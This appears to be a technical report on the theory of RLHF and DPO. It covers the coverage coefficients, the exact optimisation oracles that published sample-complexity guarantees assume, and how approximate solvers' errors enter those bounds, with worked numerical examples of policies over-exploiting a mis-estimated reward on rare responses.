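# Approximate oracles and error propagation in theoretical RLHF guarantees

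## Preference learning, its objective and the idea of coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its output. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A statistical model turns these judgments into a numerical reward, and an optimisation algorithm then shifts the language model towards high-reward responses while keeping it close to its starting point. Developers used versions of this method to build ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2. Theorists have since proved results on how many comparisons the method needs before the resulting model is close to the best achievable.

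Such a theorem usually covers a procedure that takes n labelled pairs, finds the reward function that makes the labels most likely, and then finds the policy that does best on that reward. It guarantees that the policy will fall short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks as n grows. The proof assumes that both steps are solved exactly, which training does not achieve. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained one of their reward models for three passes over the comparisons and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. This is sensible engineering, but the checkpoint is not the maximiser in the theorem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that usually handles the policy step, likewise runs for some number of updates and not until a proven optimum. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative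 Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, acknowledge that they "omit the computational challenges" by assuming an oracle, meaning a subroutine that returns the exact answer.

When approximate answers replace exact ones, their error sometimes just adds to the bound in the guarantee and sometimes enters it multiplied by a large factor. That factor often comes from coverage, a measure of how well the data represent what the trained model will write.

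### From comparisons to a reward

Given a prompt x, a policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y. A language model is therefore a policy, and the model before preference training is the reference policy π_ref. Most of the theory treats the whole response as one action and ignores the token-by-token process that produced it.

The standard assumption about labellers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a true reward r*(x, y) that nobody observes, and a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

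P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If one response has reward 2 and the other reward 1, labellers pick the better one about 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward.

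The curve also flattens quickly. A reward gap of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, and telling these apart takes many labels. This is why sample-size bounds under Bradley–Terry tend to contain a factor exponential in the range of the reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) treats this factor as intrinsic to the model.

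To estimate the reward, one picks a class of candidate functions, in practice a neural network with adjustable weights, and maximises the likelihood of the labels. With y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other, the learned reward r̂ is the member of the class that maximises

Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where the sum runs over the n pairs.

### The regularised objective and its exact solution

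Maximising r̂ outright would be a mistake, because r̂ is reliable only on the kind of response that appeared in the comparisons. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for leaving π_ref:

J_β(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 is the weight on the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

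This objective has a closed-form optimum. For a single prompt, put both terms under one average, so that the quantity to maximise is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref), which equals −β log[ π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ]. The expression in the denominator is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives one:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

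The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the unique optimum is the Gibbs policy, π = π_r. It reweights the reference policy by an exponential of the reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting steeper.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate. Practitioners therefore run PPO to approximate the Gibbs policy.

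### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum. Taking logarithms in the Gibbs formula and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting into the likelihood leaves a loss in which the policy is the only unknown:

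L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, fixed up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, when π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form.

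Inserting the implicit reward of any policy π into the Gibbs formula gives back π itself. A DPO run stopped halfway has therefore still produced a policy that is exactly optimal for some reward, but the wrong one. This makes a bad reward and a badly optimised policy the same failure in DPO, whereas they are separate failures in the pipeline with PPO.

### Coverage

Suppose the comparison pairs come from π_ref, as theorists commonly assume. The fitted reward is then accurate on average over responses that π_ref tends to write, and the new policy writes different ones. Huang and colleagues measure the mismatch with the coefficient

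C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ],

the average density ratio over responses drawn from π. It equals 1 when π = π_ref and grows as π moves towards responses that the reference rarely produces.

Take one prompt with two responses. The reference writes the common one 90% of the time and the rare one 10% of the time, and the rare one is better, with reward 1 against 0. Direct calculation gives:

| Policy | Probability of the rare response | KL from π_ref | C(π) |
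|---|---|---|---|
| Always the common response | 0 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Reference | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 2.37 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 9.99 |
| Always the rare response | 1 | 2.30 | 10 |

If the fitted reward is right on the common response and off by 0.3 on the rare one, its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.095, which looks small. Under the policy that always gives the rare response, the error is 0.3, which is larger by a factor of √10, the square root of that policy's C. More generally, Huang and colleagues prove that for reward differences, the average error under π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error on the data, up to a constant.

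The KL penalty controls coverage only weakly. For example, a policy might give probability 0.01 to a response that has probability one in a million under the reference, and leave the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is then only about 0.08, but C(π) is about 101, because KL takes the logarithm of the density ratio and C does not. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, also warn that a bounded KL divergence can still allow the error to be amplified exponentially.

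### Why single-policy coverage can be enough

Guarantees differ in which policies the data must cover. Under all-policy coverage, the required sample size grows with the largest C(π) of any policy in the class. Under single-policy coverage, it grows only with C(π) for the comparator, the one good policy that the learner wants to match.

These can differ enormously. If there are K possible responses, some response has reference probability at most 1/K, and the policy that always gives it has C of at least K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses. Restricting the policy class helps, since the maximum is then taken over fewer policies, but all-policy coverage is still a demanding requirement for a dataset.

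Xiong and colleagues split the gap between the comparator and the learned policy into two reward errors and a third term, which cannot widen the gap if the optimiser is exact. The first error is the amount by which r̂ underrates the comparator's responses. The second is the amount by which r̂ overrates the learned policy's own responses. The second is harder to control because the optimiser favours responses with high r̂, and so tends to find those where r̂ is too high. The policy it will return isn't known in advance, so a proof for a method that simply trusts r̂ has to cover every policy it might return.

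Huang and colleagues give an example of poor coverage. With n comparison pairs, the reference policy puts probability 1/2 on a safe response a₀, 1/(2n) on each of two rare responses a₁ and a₂, and the rest on a₃. The reward class contains two functions, r₁ and r₂. Both give a₀ reward 1/2 and a₃ reward 0, but r₁ gives a₁ reward 1 and a₂ reward 0, while r₂ swaps those two. The true reward function is r₁. With n = 1,000, the chance that neither rare response appears in the data is about 13.5%. The two functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return r₂.

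At β = 0.07, the DPO policy puts 56% of its probability on a₂, a response that has zero true reward and that the reference gives one time in 2,000. The policy's expected true reward is about 0.22, against 0.25 for the untrained reference and 0.5 for always answering a₀. These figures come from putting n = 1,000 into Huang and colleagues' formulas. Raising β to 0.1 would fix this case, but they also construct a more elaborate one on which DPO fails at every β.

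The learner had no hope of matching a₁, because C for always playing it is 2n, but it could hope to match a₀, for which C is 2. A pessimistic learner does this by replacing each uncertain reward with a low estimate that the data still support. Each rare response could be worth 0, while a₀ is worth 1/2 under either candidate, so the learner picks a₀.

The general argument takes one line. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give it for a choice among finitely many options, each with true reward R(a) and a lower confidence bound R⁻(a) that does not exceed it. Let â be the option with the highest lower bound and a* any option to compare it with. Then

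R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*),

so the shortfall R(a*) − R(â) is at most R(a*) − R⁻(a*), the uncertainty about a* alone. Other options can be as poorly sampled as they like. The second inequality holds because â exactly maximises the lower bound, and an approximate solver need not satisfy it.

Pessimism still requires data on the comparator itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound, in terms of coverage, for every purely offline method. Pessimism is also awkward to implement. The version in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) requires the value of C(π) for each candidate policy.

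KL regularisation allows guarantees without pessimism, but they weaken quickly as β shrinks. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the Gibbs policy never raises a response's probability by more than a factor exp(R/β), so every Gibbs policy in the class automatically has some coverage. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. In the bounds collected in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the greedy method's error falls as 1/n but has a factor exponential in 1/β, where the pessimistic method has a coverage term for the optimal policy alone. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that this difference can be real and not just the result of loose bounds. When β is small and many actions are rare in the data, the estimator without pessimism can fail where the pessimistic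 one succeeds, though his setting has observed rewards instead of comparisons.

### Optimism, when new labels are available

The discussion so far assumed a fixed dataset, but developers often collect fresh comparisons during training, and Xiong and colleagues mention teams that repeat the cycle weekly. It then makes sense to be optimistic about uncertain rewards instead of pessimistic. An optimistic learner acts on a high estimate of each uncertain reward, so in the example above it would try a₁ and a₂ because either might be worth 1. If the estimate is wrong, the learner loses some reward in that round, but the new labels reveal the mistake and the estimate comes down. A fixed dataset provides no such correction. Jiang and Xie describe optimism as encouraging the learner to leave the data distribution and pessimism as encouraging it to stay inside.

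In preference learning, the policy used for exploration can differ from the one deployed. Xiong and colleagues run two policies together. The first is the current best guess. The second supplies the other response in each pair and is chosen to differ from the first where the reward is most uncertain.

### The errors to follow

In the example with the two unseen responses, the likelihood fit was exact, the policy was the exact Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, and the reward class contained the true reward. The only error was statistical error, which remains when the number n of preference pairs is finite, even if the fit is exact. Real training adds three more kinds of error.

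- Excess loss, ε_fit, is the amount by which the average training loss of a fitted model lies above the minimum over its class.
- Policy-optimisation error, ε_opt, is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best KL-regularised value under the learned reward.
- Misspecification error, ε_app, is the distance, in a stated norm, from the true reward to the nearest member of the reward class, and it is zero under realizability, the assumption that the class contains the truth.

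## The exact oracles that the guarantees assume

Most published guarantees include only the statistical error, because the theorems assume realizability and exact oracles. The oracle assumption usually appears as a single line of pseudocode that sets π̂ to the argmax of some objective, with no tolerance, stopping rule or number of gradient steps. These maximisations vary enormously in difficulty. Some are convex problems that standard software solves to many decimal places, while others probably have no fast algorithm, even when the reward is linear.

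### What goes in and what comes out

A likelihood oracle takes the labelled pairs and a reward class and returns the exact maximum-likelihood reward r̂. If the labels are numerical scores, a regression oracle returns the least-squares fit instead. In both cases, exact means ε_fit = 0.

A policy-improvement oracle takes a reward function r, the reference policy and β, and returns the Gibbs policy π_r. Xiong and colleagues define it as exact for every prompt, so ε_opt = 0. A trained model is at best close to π_r on average over prompts like those it was trained on.

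Some algorithms don't separate the fit from the optimisation, and they need a joint oracle. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, ask for the policy that solves

max over π, min over r, of w · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r),

where L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels, w is a weight, and E_base is the average under a baseline policy. The inner minimisation looks for a reward that fits the labels tolerably well and makes π look bad, and the outer maximisation picks the policy that holds up best. The baseline is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

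*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a joint oracle for exploration. Its algorithm, XPO, minimises the DPO loss plus α · Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over responses ỹ sampled from π_ref in earlier rounds. Minimising the extra term shifts probability from responses that are likely under π_ref to other responses.

An uncertainty oracle takes a prompt x, a response y and the data, and returns a number Γ(x, y) that bounds the fitted reward's error on that pair with high probability. For a linear reward ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ is a known vector of d features, Γ has a formula. It is large when the response's features, measured from a reference vector ν, point in a direction that few comparisons in the data cover. For neural networks, Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation an open problem.

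The least demanding oracle is a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one response from a stated policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes a weak version, which samples only from π_ref, from a strong version, which samples from any policy in the class. Language models already provide the weak version. The natural measure of computation is then the number of oracle calls.

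Online algorithms often include another exact step in their last line, where they choose which policy to return. XPO returns whichever of its policies has the highest true regularised value. This value is not observed, but according to a comment in the pseudocode, the choice can be made using validation data. Xiong and colleagues also choose their final online model on a validation set. A choice based on a finite validation set has its own statistical error.

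A paper can simply assume an oracle, as Xiong and colleagues do, or it can prove a reduction, which shows that a solver with error ε still gives a good final policy and bounds how much worse that policy may be. Only a reduction includes the solver's error in its final bound. The main bounds of Xiong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues contain no such term.

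### What the published algorithms solve exactly

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, is a version of DPO that replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips the result. The table also includes two earlier pessimistic methods, one by Zhu and colleagues (2023) for linear rewards and one by Zhan and colleagues (2023) for general reward classes. Liu and colleagues describe both as returning the best policy against the most pessimistic reward in a confidence region, a set of rewards consistent with the data.

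| Analysis | What it solves exactly | Practical substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Best policy against the worst linear reward in a confidence region | Needs further approximation, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same, for a general reward class | Needs further approximation, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Xiong and colleagues, offline | Likelihood fit; uncertainty; best policy for the penalised reward | PPO on the mean of several reward models minus their variance, or DPO with an uncertainty margin |
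| Xiong and colleagues, online | In every round, the likelihood fit, its Gibbs policy, and a second policy with maximal uncertainty | PPO or DPO; as second policy, another checkpoint, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Joint max–min over policies and rewards | Gradient training on the DPO loss plus an imitation loss |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | Maximiser of the modified DPO objective | Gradient training on the same objective |
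| Xie and colleagues, XPO | In every round, the minimiser of the DPO loss plus bonus; at the end, the best policy found | Gradient training on the same loss; validation data for the final choice |

The choice of oracle can affect the design of the algorithm as well as its proof. Suppose that the reward is linear and the confidence region is an ellipsoid of radius b around the fitted parameter θ̂, shaped by the covariance matrix Σ of the feature differences in the data. Let v be the average feature vector of a policy, minus ν. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest value that any parameter in the region gives this policy, relative to ν, is

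⟨θ̂, v⟩ − b · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

One version of Xiong and colleagues' offline algorithm maximises an expression of this form minus the KL penalty. The square root depends on the whole policy, so the expression is not the average of any fixed reward, and the policy-improvement oracle cannot be applied to it. They therefore offer an alternative that subtracts an uncertainty term from the reward of each response separately. On average, this term is at least as large as the original one, because the average length of a set of vectors is at least the length of their average. But the penalised reward is an ordinary reward function, so one can optimise it with PPO.

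Liu and colleagues' substitute is further from the theory. They swap the max and the min, so that the Gibbs policy solves the inner problem in closed form. Writing the reward as an implicit reward then leaves one loss over policies, which is the DPO loss plus a weighted supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, the average of −log π over baseline responses. They prove that the swapped problem is equivalent to the original when the reward class is compact and meets a convexity condition, as a bounded linear class does. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, this combined loss can lose the single-policy guarantee. So for a neural network, even a perfect minimiser of the practical loss may not solve the problem in the theorem.

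### Which exact steps are easy

When rewards are linear in θ, the log-likelihood of the labels is concave in θ, so a standard solver can approximate the maximum to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Assuming an exact likelihood oracle is therefore harmless in this case. It is also harmless for DPO over the corresponding Gibbs policies, because the DPO loss is the negative of the same log-likelihood, with the log Z terms cancelled.

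χPO loses this property. Its objective clips the difference between two implicit rewards, so as that difference grows the objective is flat, then rises, then is flat again. A function with this shape isn't concave. The density ratio outside the logarithm also brings Z back into the formula.

XPO's objective is hard to minimise because of its bonus. For a linear reward, log π(ỹ) contains −log Z(θ), and log Z is convex in θ. Minimising α · log π(ỹ) therefore adds a concave term to a convex loss, and the sum can have many local minima. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the non-convexity and expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero, where they want exploration to help. The total loss is convex when β is large compared with the range of the reward.

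The SFT term in Liu and colleagues' loss is nearly XPO's bonus with the sign reversed. It adds log Z, so their loss stays convex for linear rewards. This makes the pessimistic loss easy to minimise in the linear case, but its guarantee does not extend to general classes. XPO's guarantee covers general policy classes but relies on a minimiser that may be infeasible to compute even in the linear case.

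### The price of a sample from the Gibbs policy

Building the policy-improvement oracle by writing down π_r token by token is no easier than computing Z(x), because the Gibbs probability of the next token is proportional to its probability under π_ref times the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways π_ref might finish the response.

Drawing samples from π_r looks more promising, because rejection sampling does not need Z(x). Let R(x) be the highest reward that any response to the prompt x can get. Draw y from π_ref and keep it with probability

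exp( −(R(x) − r(x, y))/β ).

The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the kept responses follow the Gibbs policy exactly. Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) applies DPO to responses it selects this way.

Rejection sampling keeps very few responses. Xiong and colleagues consider a prompt where the reward gap between an average response and the best one is 1, with β = 0.1. The acceptance rate is exp(−10), or about 0.000045, so one accepted response takes about 22,000 draws on average, and a pair for DPO takes twice that. RSO fixes both the number of candidates and the number it accepts, so at such low rates its output no longer follows π_r closely. Xiong and colleagues warn that training on this output can give worse results than plain DPO.

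"Average" in this example means the average of exp(r/β), which a few excellent responses can dominate. The overall acceptance rate is Z(x)/exp(R(x)/β). Its inverse is the expected number of draws, which by the Gibbs formula equals the largest value of π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all responses. We write C_∞(π) for the largest density ratio of a policy, to distinguish it from the average ratio C(π) in the previous section.

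In the earlier example with two responses, the reference gave the better one 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, rejection sampling takes only about ten draws, although the best response's reward exceeds the ordinary average under π_ref by 0.9. The number of draws needed per sample therefore depends on how well π_ref covers the good responses, and a large reward gap requires many draws only when good responses are rare.

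Xiong and colleagues propose to reach the Gibbs policy by starting with a very large β and lowering it in steps. Each step draws its proposals from the previous distribution. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, their rule gives 11 steps, and each accepts about 40% of its proposals instead of 0.004%.

This doesn't help if one filters the same pool of responses 11 times, because the overall acceptance rate is still 0.4029¹¹ ≈ exp(−10). In general, the product of the acceptance rates along any such sequence equals the one-step rate. The gain comes from generating fresh samples at each stage, which requires a model that already follows the intermediate distribution. Training that model is another approximate step, and its error carries over into the next stage's proposals.

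Gradual training can nevertheless move a policy much further from the starting model than rejection sampling can in practice. Xiong and colleagues cite PPO runs in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25. The logarithm of the largest density ratio is at least the KL divergence, so sampling such a policy by rejection from the starting model would take at least e²⁵ draws per response on average, or about 70 billion. These runs do not show that PPO ends near the Gibbs policy for its reward. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, is the usual low-compute alternative. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16, and in general it does not sample from π_r.

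### How coverage limits running time

Foster and colleagues ask how much computation a learner needs when it can choose which responses to have scored. Their learner receives numerical rewards, though they note that their main algorithms extend to comparisons. Its policies are the Gibbs policies of linear rewards, and a response's features are available only after the sampling oracle has produced that response. They count labels and oracle calls separately.

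Their lower bound applies even with the strong oracle, which in this setting provides free samples from the Gibbs policy of any linear reward. A learner with this oracle therefore has Xiong and colleagues' policy-improvement oracle in sampling form. For rewards with range 1, the theorem says that the learner must either label at least one eighth of all possible responses or make a number of oracle calls of order at least

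min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C* },

where C* is the allowed upper limit on C_∞ of the optimal policy.

The proof uses a problem with one good response, unknown to the learner, that π_ref rarely generates. Nearly every policy in the class is also unlikely to generate it, except those whose parameter θ points close to the true θ*. The learner can search over directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the dimension d, or draw from π_ref until the response appears, which takes about C_∞ draws. An exact policy oracle doesn't help because the learner doesn't know which reward to give it.

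This bound depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1 with 1,000 features, the two exponential terms are only about 150, so the theorem by itself does not rule out practical computation. At β = 0.02 with 125,000 features, they are about 70 billion, and the bound grows with C* up to that level.

An algorithm can learn from few labels even when π_ref has poor coverage. For linear rewards, XPO needs a number of labels polynomial in d, whatever π_ref covers, but it requires solving a hard minimisation problem. Online DPO just samples from its current policy, which takes little computation. However, it can need as many labels as the smaller of C_∞ and exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward, so poor coverage can increase the number of labels it needs.

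Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses a number of labels that does not depend on coverage and a number of weak-oracle calls that is polynomial in C_∞. It first draws many pairs from π_ref and requests labels only for those whose difference in features is sufficiently new, which builds a small set of pairs covering the directions that matter for the optimal policy. It then alternates between fitting the reward by least squares and collecting labels on responses from the Gibbs policy of a truncated reward, which is zero in directions that the selected pairs do not cover. Without truncation, a wrongly fitted reward can have a Gibbs policy with a far larger C_∞ than the optimal policy, and sampling from it would take far more computation.

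SpannerSampling is also a reduction. Its sampler estimates Z from a finite number of draws, then tries rejection sampling a limited number of times. If every attempt fails, it returns a plain sample from π_ref. The theorem covers the algorithm with this imperfect sampler and sets the allowed failure probability to one over the number of exploration rounds. The theory still assumes an exact least-squares fit, but that problem is convex. One practical drawback is that choosing the sampler's settings requires a value for the optimal policy's C_∞. Another is that the final policy is not a single trained network, and even after training, each response from it takes a number of draws from π_ref proportional to C_∞, up to logarithmic factors.

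Foster and colleagues prove that a cleverer training loss cannot avoid this in the worst case, for algorithms that collect labels only on responses from policies in the class. These algorithms include any method that chooses its exploration policy by minimising a loss over the class, such as XPO and online DPO. Assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfaction problems, no such algorithm can keep both the number of labels polynomial in d and 1/β and the running time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). The proof encodes a logical formula in the features, so that finding a useful exploration policy means finding an assignment that satisfies many of the formula's clauses.

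It follows that XPO's argmin has no efficient implementation for linear rewards in general. Nor can it be efficiently approximated to the accuracy that XPO's guarantee needs, because a fast solver that always reached that accuracy would make XPO an algorithm that the theorem rules out. But the theorem concerns worst-case instances, so gradient descent may still do well on the losses that arise in practice.

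Working token by token can greatly reduce the number of oracle calls. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient as the largest density ratio for any single next token, given the preceding tokens. For a 20-token response, this coefficient can be 2 while the ratio for the whole response is 2²⁰, or about a million. Their algorithm makes a number of oracle calls polynomial in the token-level coefficient, and the number of labels it needs does not depend on coverage. It requires the optimal policy to have a linear softmax form at every token, which a linear reward on whole responses does not guarantee. Its other polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

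## What an incompletely optimised policy costs

A PPO run ends when the compute budget is spent or the reward curve flattens. It returns a policy π̂ that differs from the Gibbs policy of the learned reward, but the guarantee for Xiong and colleagues' offline algorithm requires the two to be the same. A short calculation repairs the proof, and the optimisation error ε_opt then appears once in the bound, with no coverage factor. But incomplete optimisation also changes which responses the policy generates, and this change can make the policy worse by much more than ε_opt, or make it better.

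### Where the proofs use the exact optimum

Let π be the comparator and π_r̂ the Gibbs policy of the learned reward r̂. Write J for the KL-regularised objective under the true reward r*, and J_r̂ for the same objective with r̂ in its place. Averages run over prompts as well as responses. Xiong and colleagues begin with an identity that holds for any π̂ and any r̂:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(π̂).

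The decomposition holds because J and J_r̂ contain the same KL penalties, so everything involving r̂ cancels. The first two terms are the reward errors described earlier, from underrating the comparator's responses and overrating the trained policy's. Exact optimisation matters only for the remaining difference, J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(π̂). Xiong and colleagues show that this difference equals −β·KL(π‖π_r̂) when π̂ = π_r̂, so it cannot widen the gap.

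Other proofs discard this difference at the same point. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) drops it because π̂ is by definition the maximiser, and *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does the same when it reviews the standard argument. But *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), in its proof for the gap without a KL penalty, keeps the policy's shortfall under the learned reward as a separate term and bounds it with a dedicated lemma.

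### The shortfall is a KL divergence

The derivation of the Gibbs policy showed that every policy satisfies

J_r̂(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r̂),

with log Z averaged over prompts. The maximum is β log Z, and ε_opt is the distance of π̂ from it, so

ε_opt = β log Z − J_r̂(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π_r̂).

This identity is well known. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it in this form and describes log Z as the ceiling on performance. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) uses a version for multi-step decisions, where the value gap is a weighted sum of KL divergences over the states that the current policy visits. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a version for more general state and action spaces.

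Applying the identity to both π and π̂ turns J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(π̂) into ε_opt − β·KL(π‖π_r̂), and so

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + ε_opt − β·KL(π‖π_r̂).

Xiong and colleagues prove only the case ε_opt = 0. This report derives the general formula, which is an equality, so this step adds no slack. The maximum in ε_opt is over all policies, so it also includes any shortfall that arises because the network cannot represent π_r̂. For DPO, if r̂ is the policy's own implicit reward, ε_opt is always zero and all of the error is in r̂.

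Small errors accumulate over long responses. The KL divergence between two policies is the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions along a response drawn from π̂. If these average 0.001 over 500 tokens, the total is 0.5, and ε_opt is 0.05 when β = 0.1.

π̂ can differ greatly from π_r̂ even when ε_opt is small. Suppose π̂ gives zero probability to responses outside some set and keeps the relative probabilities of π_r̂ inside it. If π_r̂ gives this set probability q, then ε_opt = β log(1/q). At β = 0.1, a policy that excludes responses to which π_r̂ gives 90% probability in total has an ε_opt of only 0.23.

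### How a small shortfall can have a larger effect

In the exact case the proof evaluates the overrating term at π_r̂. Now it has to evaluate it at π̂. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest values of r̂ − r* over the responses to a prompt, maximised over prompts. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions' probabilities by the square root of half their KL divergence, gives

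| E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − E_π_r̂[r̂ − r*] | ≤ D·√( ε_opt/(2β) ).

With D = 1, β = 0.1 and ε_opt = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.22, or 22 times ε_opt. This value is a worst case, and the change can go in either direction. Because the bound scales with the square root of ε_opt, no fixed multiple of ε_opt can replace it when ε_opt is small.

Approximate policies pose a further problem for proofs that use the automatic coverage of Gibbs policies. A Gibbs policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(R/β), but this limit does not hold for approximate policies. Suppose π̂ is π_r̂ with 1% of its probability moved to a response that π_r̂ produces once in 10¹² draws. That response becomes ten billion times more likely, but ε_opt is only about 0.022 at β = 0.1.

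The faster rates that KL regularisation allows also depend on exactness. Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that the exact Gibbs policy of r̂ falls short of the true optimum π* by at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error, measured under a Gibbs policy whose reward lies between r̂ and r*. Because the loss is quadratic in the reward error, their two-stage algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε for a small target gap ε, where the standard argument needs 1/ε². For an approximate policy, the formula above and Pinsker's inequality give

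J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − J(π_r̂) ] + ε_opt + D·√( ε_opt/(2β) ),

and the last term is at most ε_opt + D²/(8β). An approximate solver therefore adds up to 2·ε_opt plus another quadratic term. But D is the error on the worst response and not an average. Keeping it small takes a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient times 1/ε, at least by this route, whereas Zhao, Ye and colleagues' own result only adds the coverage coefficient to the 1/ε term. This bound is also derived here and is not in their paper.

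Pessimism removes the difficulty. If r̂ never exceeds r*, the overrating term is at most zero for every policy, wherever the optimiser stopped, so

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r* − r̂] + ε_opt.

One version of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's reward. Its published bound is twice the comparator's average penalty, minus a KL term. Using an approximate solver adds ε_opt to this bound.

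### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference policy assigns probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The learned reward r̂ equals the true reward on the two common responses but is 1.0 on the rare one. Let β = 0.1, and let the under-optimised policy be the Gibbs policy of r̂ for β = 0.2, which has moved only part of the way from the reference to the optimum for β = 0.1.

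| Policy | Probability of the rare response | True reward | Overrating | ε_opt | J(π*) − J(π̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.010 | 0.536 | 0.008 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| Under-optimised | 0.089 | 0.520 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Exact optimum of r̂ | 0.472 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.314 |

The comparator is π*, the Gibbs policy of r*. The underrating term (−0.0002) and the KL term (−0.064) are the same in every row, and adding them to the overrating and ε_opt gives the last column. As the optimiser improves, ε_opt falls from 0.071 to zero, but the gap in the last column grows by a factor of about 20.

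If the pessimistic reward (0.45, 0.55, 0.15) replaces r̂, the exact optimum has a true reward of 0.564 and the under-optimised policy has 0.551, so finishing the optimisation helps. This is the most favourable kind of pessimism, because the estimate is 0.05 below r* for every response and its Gibbs policy is therefore π*. Stopping early lowers the regularised value by exactly ε_opt, which is 0.003 here.

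More optimisation is not always better, even when the reward estimate is low. The reward (0.48, 0.45, 0) is also below r* everywhere, but it ranks the two common responses in the wrong order. Its exact optimum has a true reward of 0.532, slightly less than the reference policy's. Pessimism does limit the loss in regularised value. With the reference policy as comparator, the bound allows a loss of 0.073, and the actual loss is 0.0055.

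### Early stopping as accidental protection

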